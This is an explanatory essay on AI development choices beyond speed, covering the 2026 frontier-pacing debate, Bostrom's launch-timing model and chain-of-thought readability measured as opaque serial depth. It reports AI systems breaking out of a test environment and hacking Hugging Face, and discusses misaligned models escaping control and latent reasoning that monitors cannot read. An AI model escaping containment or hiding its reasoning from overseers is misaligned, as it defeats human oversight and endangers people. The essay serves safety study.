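# Which AI development choices are independent of overall speed

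## How fast to build AI, and what the question leaves out

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide how quickly to improve their systems, but also how those systems reason, who may have copies of them, and what they may do without asking permission, among other things. Public debate has mostly been about speed, meaning how quickly the most capable AI systems improve. These systems are called frontier models, and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build nearly all of them. The other decisions are development choices, meaning decisions about how to build, share or use AI that can differ between two worlds with the same AI capabilities on the same date.

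### The argument over pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They worried that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could lead to progress that outruns anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. The reason, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, is that a company that slows down alone cedes ground to less cautious rivals, and labs want a neutral party that can hold all of them to the same rules at once.

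Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, when 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, afterwards conceded on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

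In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) went further and called on companies to slow the improvement of their models now. Amodei wanted this partly because AI had begun, around the summer, to speed up its own development. The Hugging Face break-in had also persuaded him that a more capable group of equally misaligned systems (systems whose goals diverge from what their developers intended) could do catastrophic damage, perhaps taking over the internet within six to twelve months. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify compliance. He did not propose halting technical progress. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had failed over the question of what anyone would do with the extra time. The models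 of 2023 were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways, but by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from studying current models, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also recalled that people used to ask him whether AI's benefits justified its risks, as if the odds of a good outcome were fixed. He thinks the odds depend on how the builders behave, so people have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to. He still rejects stopping, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe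 development is possible.

Some readers found this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) revised an earlier comparison, in which AI development was like driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After reading that Anthropic would, as an experiment, keep each new frontier model off capabilities research for 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He recommended stopping the car. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, then hard negotiation with China over an international slowdown, with development resuming only if the talks fail. Lifland and colleagues do not expect anyone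 to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with high confidence. They estimate that delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, thought even the July letter was too soft. He would have written of an option to stop, where its signatories wrote of an option to "buy time." In October 2025, a mixed group of scientists, celebrities and faith leaders had already called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*).

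Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants no slowdown at all. At a conference in September, he told the audience to run as fast as they could and said that no new laws were necessary, according to *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"* reports the same call for speed, but he added, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that going slower makes AI development smoother, and that smoother development is faster.

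All these people's positions fit on one line from "stop" to "accelerate". Soares and Häggström are at the "stop" end, with Lifland close by, Amodei is somewhere in the middle, and Huang is at the "accelerate" end. Even Rao's paradox is about the best way to move along this line. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defined pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and complained that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, drew this line as a slider from "Faster" to "Slower" that shifts a company's computing power out of capabilities research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on that research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. Their slider changes more than the pace, though, because the freed computing power goes to customers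 and safety research.

Other remarks in the same debate are not about how fast to build AI. Huang's proviso about unsafe products is one example. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked who would do the pacing, and objected to letting the industry police itself while Amodei's own company was winning the race. Amodei and his critics also disagree about how much good practice can achieve at any speed. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, granted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considered even Anthropic's idea of best practice woefully inadequate for a race to superintelligence.

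### A model whose main variable is a date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) used mathematical models to examine when superintelligence should be launched if the aim is to maximise the remaining life expectancy of people alive now.

He starts from the fact that people also die while the world waits. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose the only options are to launch now or never, and a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Launching gives the average person more expected years of life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

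Timing enters once safety research can lower the risk. Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and let that probability shrink at a continuous rate *r* for as long as the launch waits. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best launch date, in years from now, is

*t\** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

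unless the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, in which case the best date is today. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 5 percent calls for immediate launch, 20 percent for a wait of about eight months, and 50 percent for a little over nine years.

Bostrom then accounts for discounting of the future, quality of life and aversion to risk. He also considers the possibility that safety research progresses fastest just after there is a finished system to study. For many settings of the model, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent.

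The basic model represents how people build the system only through *p*₀ and *r*, and it takes both as given. When safety improves by 10 percent a year, halving the risk takes about six and a half years of waiting. A design decision that halved *p*₀ would achieve the same reduction immediately, without the deaths that would occur during the wait. No timing formula can settle whether any real decision has an effect that large, which is an empirical question. Bostrom concedes that he wrote as if the world had "a knob for different dates". He also leaves aside distributional questions of who and how, though he allows that the answers may be correlated with when.

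### What a model is, and two ways it can do harm

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine the output it produces for any input. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on examples, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have scored better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are stored in files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further for purposes its developer never intended. Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download.

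A developer can instead keep the files and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive the model's answers. The developer can then log those requests, refuse them or cut the customer off, which it can't do with a copy on someone else's machine.

Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem before it acts or answers. The model usually does this by writing text for itself, called a chain of thought, which people with access can read. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, which can take minutes or days. It might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

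Such systems can cause harm in two ways. One is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal has a model write the code for a cyberattack. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. According to Amodei, misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A measure can therefore reduce one risk without affecting the other. For example, checking customers' identities may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it has no effect on a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

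### The same month in two worlds

Imagine two worlds, A and B, that reach the same level of AI capability in the same month, say June 2028. In each, the best model can do a month of a skilled engineer's work without help and has a specialist's knowledge of biology. A chart of AI progress would look the same for both.

In World A, the model reasons in text that people can read. Its developer keeps the weights on guarded servers. Agents may search, draft and test freely, but a person has to approve any payment, deletion or change to a live system. The developer has connected the model to office software and scientific databases but kept it away from power grids and the computers that train its successor. Outside inspectors and automated monitors review records of its actions. Vetted biologists and security researchers can use its full abilities, while the public gets a version that declines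 the riskiest requests.

In World B the model reasons in internal numbers that nobody can read, and anyone can download its weights. Agents run for weeks without approval inside banks, utilities and the developer's own research programme, and nobody reviews whatever logs exist. A stranger with a new account can use the same capabilities as a national laboratory.

A and B are at the same point on the line from "stop" to "accelerate", but an attacker would have a far easier time in B, and a misaligned model could go unnoticed for longer there. B also has advantages, because independent researchers can examine the weights for flaws and nobody depends on a single company for access. The comparison assumes that A's precautions don't slow it down, which a sceptic would deny. The extra cost, delay or lost performance that a safer choice imposes is called its safety tax. If the tax is large, A reaches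 the same capability later than B, so the choice between them is partly about speed.

A and B differ in six choices:

| Development choice | Question |
|---|---|
| Architecture and readable reasoning | Does the model do its reasoning in text that people can read? |
| Openness | Who holds the weights? |
| Agent autonomy | What may an agent do without a person's approval? |
| Deployment surface | To which places, tools and users is the system connected? |
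| Monitoring | Who watches what the system does, and how much can they see? |
| Access tiers | Which users may use which capabilities? |

Companies' positions on at least one of these choices, whether to release open weights, do not follow from their views on speed. Four days before the pacing letter, Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, which 235 companies signed. Willison (2026) compares the two letters in *Open letters about AI development*. Nvidia, whose chief executive opposes any slowdown, signed the open-weights letter. OpenAI, which endorsed the pacing letter, signed it a little later. Anthropic also endorsed the pacing letter but did not sign the open-weights letter, although it said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

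## What makes a choice independent of speed

The comparison of Worlds A and B left out the safety tax. When that tax is included, "independent of speed" can mean several things, and a choice can be independent in one sense but not in another.

### Three senses of independence

A choice is separable if it can differ while capability and date stay fixed. Every development choice is separable by definition. The test is easy to pass because developers can compensate for a choice that would otherwise slow them down. Suppose that keeping a model's reasoning readable makes training 20 percent more expensive. The model could still reach the same capability in June 2028 as one with unreadable reasoning if its developer bought more computers.

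A choice is pace-neutral if it leaves the dates unchanged without anyone compensating for it. In this example, readable reasoning is not pace-neutral, because the model would come later without the extra computers.

A pace-neutral choice is not the same as a free one, meaning one that costs no money and doesn't reduce performance. Checking customers' identities costs money and annoys people, but it need not delay the next model. Publishing a model's weights costs almost nothing, but rivals who study them may finish their own next model sooner.

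Overall speed here means how soon the most capable AI systems anywhere arrive. If a precaution delays the third-place company by three months, the frontier advances as fast as before. The same delay at the leading company holds back the frontier, but only until the runner-up catches up. A precaution can therefore set back the company that takes it without changing the overall pace of AI development.

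Some safety work speeds up AI development. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes progress on aligning AI systems as "very intertwined" with general progress. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It was an advance in alignment and was also key to training the first AI assistants. Some safer options also do not exist until capabilities reach a certain level. In his other example, nobody could monitor a model's chain of thought until reasoning models had one.

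### Risk as a function of speed and choices

Write the risk of a catastrophe as *R*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is the speed of development and *x* stands for all the development choices together. Suppose developers switch from choices *x* to safer choices *x′*, and the switch changes the speed from *s* to *s′*. The change in risk has two parts:

*R*(*s′*, *x′*) − *R*(*s*, *x*) = [*R*(*s*, *x′*) − *R*(*s*, *x*)] + [*R*(*s′*, *x′*) − *R*(*s*, *x′*)]

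The first bracket is the effect of the choices at a fixed speed. The second is the effect of any change in speed they cause, which is zero if the choices are pace-neutral. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent, the safer choices alone would lower it to 12 percent, and the delay they cause lowers it further, to 10 percent. Then eight of the ten percentage points of reduction come from the choices themselves and two come from the delay.

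Going slower might also raise the risk. A delay could let a less careful developer take the lead, or leave people exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI would help remove.

Speed and choices interact if the benefit of careful choices depends on the speed. Here are two sets of invented figures for the risk of catastrophe:

| Assumption | Fast, careless | Fast, careful | Slow, careless | Slow, careful |
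|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care works equally well at any speed | 30% | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Care needs time to work | 30% | 27% | 24% | 8% |

Under the first assumption, care removes two thirds of the risk whether development is fast or slow, so there is a strong case for working on the choices and leaving speed alone. Under the second, care alone reduces the risk by three points and slowing alone by six, but the two together reduce it by 22. Most of the benefit then comes from the combination, so it makes little sense to ask whether speed or direction matters more. Pachocki wants both of what he sees as the main options: steering the research towards alignment and monitoring, and coordinating to slow it down.

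### From the direction of invention to defensive acceleration

Economists had separated the rate of invention from its direction by 1962, when Nelson introduced *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*, a volume of papers on the economic and social factors behind invention. The rate is how much a society invents, and the direction is what it invents. A government can double its energy research budget and keep the same mix of projects, or keep the budget the same and move the money from coal to solar power.

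In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) based safety advice on this distinction. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could destroy humanity if the banned technology is a robot that copies itself in the wild. People have some power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.

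Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up, since it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world had dangerous nanotechnology but no defence against it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would classify it that way today. Around 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and by 2024 the reverse was true. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar.

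*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a method for governments and funders, modelled on the promotion of low-emission energy. The method involves looking for cases where changing the relative timing of two technologies would reduce a specific risk. The first version presented this as a principle of responsible innovation, while the 2023 revision presents it more modestly as one perspective among several. The method works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and can change its timing, and the group found that both are sometimes possible.

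Anders Sandberg, a member of that group, gives examples of the three kinds of technology worth speeding up in his own chapter. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology, such as the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, although the military resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. A defensive technology protects people without changing the hazard. A substitute does the same job with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced ozone-depleting ones. Sandberg adds in *Differential Technology Development* that safety features often achieve little if engineers add them late.

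Differential development is broader than a development choice. It means speeding up some technologies and slowing down others, so it is not independent of speed. The six choices concern the form and use of a single technology on a given date. The two ideas overlap when a safer choice requires a separate invention. For example, a developer can choose to monitor its agents well only if someone has built a good monitor in time.

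Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a political condition. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power. *d/acc* (2025) argues that protection should not depend on "the good guys" being in charge, because central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. Buterin regards closed source code as a mild form of harmful central control, and counts customer identity checks among the side effects that good AI rules should avoid. He is therefore closer to World B than to World A on openness and access, but closer to A on agent autonomy, because he wants AI to be a tool that responds regularly to its user.

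According to the critique Buterin found most compelling, people could build all these defences if they had half a century to prepare. If they had perhaps three years until human-level AI and three more until superintelligence, they would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin first proposed legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. For instance, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new authorisation every week. He thinks a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. This case belongs in the second row of the table above, in which care needs time.

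### Four premises

The case for attending to direction, whatever happens to speed, needs four premises:

1. At a given level of capability, real alternatives exist.
2. The alternatives differ in risk.
3. Someone is able to choose among them.
4. The choice will hold under competition.

### Whether real alternatives exist

*The future of AI is already written*, an essay by the founders of the work-automation start-up Mechanize, argues that humanity has little choice over how technology develops. It says that physical constraints and economic incentives lead humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in the same order and the same way. The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor. It acknowledges that the world stopped human cloning but does not find the example persuasive. Sandberg thinks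 the ban worked because hardly anyone wanted the technology, which supports the essay's position.

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg discusses, is a weaker and more careful version of this idea. It holds that if research and development never effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. For example, Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 someone had built most of it.

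The conjecture concerns capabilities in the very long run and does not specify which technology provides them, or when. For example, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching inside a computer. Vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and could then have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Sandberg concludes that technology is "fundamentally choosable" even if the conjecture is true, because there are far more possible combinations of parts than anyone could explore.

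Mechanize's claim about order and manner is much stronger, and the Cosmos Institute disputes it, arguing that people have steered technology before and that AI needs an equivalent of renewable energy. Solar power is a decent precedent. According to Sandberg, governments and firms kept investing in it while it was uncompetitive, and the price of a panel fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total shipped. Mechanize could answer that solar power, like water, followed the easiest path once it was cheap. But early investment had changed which path was easiest, which is all the premise requires.

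A simpler reply to Mechanize's argument is that most of the six choices are rules about a system that already exists, not inventions: who may copy a file, which actions need a signature, which machines a model may reach and who may open an account. People could still choose these rules even if physics and economics fixed every invention in advance. Mechanize's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the choice of architecture than to the other five.

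### Whether the alternatives differ in risk

People who agree that direction matters often disagree about which direction is safe, and Nielsen gives several examples. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's missile shield would make the United States more willing to strike first, even though a missile shield looks defensive. Some well-informed people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others told him that they are obviously offensive. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Knowing that the options differ is of little use if people can't tell which is safer.

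Sandberg grants that forecasts of this kind are often bad. For example, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. He thinks forecasts are easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Anyone who compared the energy in chemical and nuclear reactions could predict that a nuclear weapon would be more destructive. By this standard, the effect of unreadable reasoning on oversight is fairly easy to predict, because unreadability is its defining feature. The effect of open weights is harder to predict because it depends on how thousands of strangers use them.

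Mowshowitz accepts that builders can make AI much more dangerous by doing their jobs badly. He objects to what he calls the "operational excellence" theory, that competent work and moderate caution bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. In the notation above, Mowshowitz thinks that at the present speed *R*(*s*, *x*) is too high for every available *x*. The choices could still differ greatly in risk. If careless work carried a 60 percent chance of catastrophe and the best practice 30 percent, the best practice would halve the risk but still leave it unacceptably high.

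This objection doesn't refute the premise, but it applies more strongly to Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy of competing at the frontier while showing rivals that responsible practices are possible. Mowshowitz replies that this encourages the rivals to race to superintelligence as well. If he is right, Anthropic's example improves *x* but also raises *s*, and the second effect could outweigh the first.

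### Whether anyone can choose

Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but OpenAI doesn't make this a priority because it regards AI that can do AI research, including alignment research, as more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, takes this as an answer to people who say that nobody can guide the path of AI capabilities. The example shows that a company can steer which capabilities it builds, but not that it can steer towards safety. Mowshowitz would rather OpenAI's models were better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving themselves.

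A company also has little control over what other companies do. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", which applies to any action that one party can take on everyone's behalf. Suppose ten well-meaning developers each have a model whose weights would be dangerous to publish. Each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 50 developers, it is about 92 percent.

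The curse works in reverse for helpful actions. If ten funders consider paying for a better monitoring tool and nine wrongly turn it down, the tenth still funds it. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for choices that one developer can make alone, such as reviewing its own agents' logs, and least likely to hold for those that work only if everybody abstains.

Sandberg's survey of past bans similarly suggests that bans have tended to work when the technology needed large, visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, and when there was a single point of decision. They have tended to fail for anything light and portable. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. Training a frontier model requires huge data centres, which a regulator can find, but the finished weights are as easy to copy as encryption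 code.

### Whether the choice holds under competition

Buterin, who wants technology to advance, thinks that "not advancing is unstable" in a world without totalitarian control, because whoever cheats most and finds deniable ways to advance anyway gets ahead. He admits that restraint has worked for a time in some areas, including nuclear non-proliferation. His argument is about slowing down, but it applies equally to any precaution that puts a company at a disadvantage.

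Pachocki's essay gives an example of this. OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Yet he also says that the field as a whole should not greatly accelerate this research, especially in the short term. So the chief scientist of a leading company can steer its research, but competition largely determines the direction. If even he feels bound by competition, a smaller company is less likely to manage to keep up an expensive precaution alone.

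Competition can make products safer. Nielsen describes a "safety loop" in which customers notice a danger and producers respond. For example, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. The loop works when customers bear the harm themselves, soon and visibly, but works badly when the harm falls on outsiders, takes years to appear or is hard to measure. A bank whose AI agent deletes customer records will pay for an approval step next time, but no customer has the same reason to pay for a slightly lower chance that AI systems escape human control.

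Liability would create an incentive to prevent some harms that the market ignores. Buterin would place it on users first, and then on the companies that develop and deploy AI. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it. He concedes that none of this would bind the military. Competition also erodes a precaution less when its safety tax (the money, time or performance a developer gives up to adopt it) is small, because developers then gain little by dropping it.

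A choice may also last because it came early. Today's systems shape the ones that follow, so even someone who sees no danger of extinction has a reason to care where development starts. If the first AI with roughly human abilities had been a simulation of a human brain, later systems would probably have been quite different from those that followed language models. Sandberg writes that the first technology to arrive can shape later ones by attracting investment, setting standards, gathering users and influencing the law. Sceptics point out that societies have usually been able to correct early mistakes. Early choices persist whether they are good or bad, so if developers settled on unreadable reasoning, that would be hard to undo.

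### Four hard cases

Some decisions are difficult to classify as choices about speed or about direction:

| Decision | Separable? | Pace-neutral? | Free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an architecture | Yes, if a permitted design can match it | Only if the banned design has no advantage | Rarely |
| Publishing weights | Yes | Doubtful for a frontier model, likely for an older one | Cheap to do, but may cost sales |
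| Withholding release while training continues | Yes | Roughly, though it could go either way | No |
| Limiting AI's part in AI research | In principle | No | No |

Banning an architecture leaves the pace of AI development unchanged only if the banned design offers no advantage. Few developers would want such a design, so the ban would do little. A ban that matters will therefore usually slow development at first. The slowdown may shrink, because banning a young technology moves money and talent to the permitted designs, which then improve.

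People may object to publishing a model's weights because it adds to misuse or because it speeds up AI development. Publishing a frontier model does both if outsiders build on it, so an opponent should say which one they object to. Publishing a model that is a year behind the frontier has little effect on how fast the best systems improve, but it still changes who can misuse that model.

A developer that withholds a model from the public while training its successor delays public access but does not itself slow progress at the frontier. The developer gives up revenue, which might delay later models. It also frees the computers that would have served the model to customers, and if it uses them for research, the next model may come sooner. In the meantime, the public is safer from misuse, but employees who keep using the model are no safer if it is misaligned.

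Limiting AI's part in AI research is the hardest case to separate from speed, and Amodei calls his own proposed limit a "speed limit". OpenAI reports that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If an agent's day of work were equivalent to a researcher's, removing the agents would cut the company's research labour by three quarters, and it would need four times as many researchers to keep the same schedule. The actual slowdown could be smaller, since research also depends on computing power, but no company could hire that many experts quickly.

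Some versions of the limit are closer to a development choice than others. A cap on the share of research that AI may do works by slowing research down. Another rule might let AI do any amount of research, provided that a person understands and approves every change to how the next model is trained. This rule could slow research just as much if there are few reviewers, but its purpose is to keep people in control of the process, and faster reviewing would reduce the delay without defeating that purpose.

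## Architecture and readable reasoning

A model's architecture specifies which calculations it performs, and in what order, to produce each word. Nearly all frontier models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer must write down intermediate results to work through a long problem, which is a large part of why people can follow its reasoning. Some newer designs can reason for longer without writing anything down.

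### Why a transformer has to write

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does calculations on the results of the layer below. A layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but no result travels back down the stack. Once the top layer has produced a token, the model adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom, so that token is the only information from the top layer that reaches the bottom layer.

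A forward pass, which is one trip through the model's layers, involves billions of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. If a problem takes 300 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can do 50 per pass, it has to write down at least five intermediate results before it reaches the answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

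A model that has to write out its reasoning won't necessarily write it readably. People can understand a model's notes because the model first learned to predict human text, so it tends to use words in their ordinary meanings. Later training rewards the model for solving hard problems, whether or not anyone can follow the notes. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) think this later training has shaped the notes less than the human text has, but that this may change if developers do much more of it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

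Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers and never writes as text. Every transformer does some of it within each pass, and several designs allow more. A model with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Developers like this design because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, allows much more latent reasoning. It feeds the numbers from the top layer back into the bottom one, so the model can take many steps in a row without writing any text. A model could also store internal numbers in a memory and read them back in a later session. Researchers call reasoning in such a private code "neuralese".

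### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to measure how much a design can do between one readable point and the next. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and measure the circuit's depth, which is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers has depth three, because the circuit can do four additions in parallel, then two, then one. Counting layers would not work as a measure, because "layer" has no firm definition.

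Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so its depth is that of the shallowest:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*)

The definition counts only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the model's weights. Without this limit, a giant table of the right answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. The researchers then mark certain points in the computation, such as the tokens, as interpretable. For each interpretable point *u*, let *f*ᵤ be the function that computes *u* from the interpretable points before it. The model's opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(*f*ᵤ), the length of the longest chain of calculation that never passes through anything a person can read.

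Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is infeasible in practice, but the depth of any circuit that works is an upper bound on the minimum. For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the bound rises from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, an increase of only about 2.6 times for a model 27 times as large.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer. They allow slightly different operations, so their figures do not match Google DeepMind's exactly:

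depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Take a small transformer with 12 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and a text of 8,192 tokens. The logarithms are 10 and 13, so each layer contributes 40 + 13 + 17 = 70, and the whole stack has a depth of 840. If a looped version runs the same 12 layers four times before each token, its depth is 4 × 840 = 3,360. That is the depth of a plain transformer with 48 layers, although the looped model has to store only 12. A version that works like COCONUT multiplies the depth by the number of steps it takes without writing:

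| Design | Passes between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 1 | 840 |
| Looped transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 4 | 3,360 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 840,000 |

The plain transformer may also perform 840,000 operations in sequence while writing its 1,000 tokens, but a reader can see a new token after every 840. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want this combination of a lot of serial reasoning and very little that is opaque.

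Looping is therefore a matter of degree, since it multiplies a model's depth by the number of loops, whether four or 100. The exception is a variant in which layers at different depths share their stored results. Its opaque depth grows with every token, so Sheffield and colleagues regard it as much more dangerous.

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much computation a model can do in sequence between points a person can read. The limit is set by the model's design, and a well-trained model may do far more within 840 operations than a badly trained one. The figure also depends on someone's judgement of which points are readable.

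### DiffusionGemma

That judgement makes a large difference for DiffusionGemma, a model that Google released in 2026. Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, until the text settles. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate words in proportion to their probability.

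*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the depth under both assumptions. If nobody can read what passes between revisions, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model on which Google based DiffusionGemma. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

To find out which assumption was closer to the truth, the team restricted the blended numbers to words with a probability above 3 percent. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it had not been relying on whatever the restriction removed. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85 percent of the remaining words were the final word for that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning, so the numbers were mostly guesses at the finished text. In separate tests, monitors that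 read the model's output could infer facts about its behaviour roughly as well as they could for Gemma 4. The team points out that most of these answers ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma completes one canvas before starting the next, much as an ordinary model writes one token after another.

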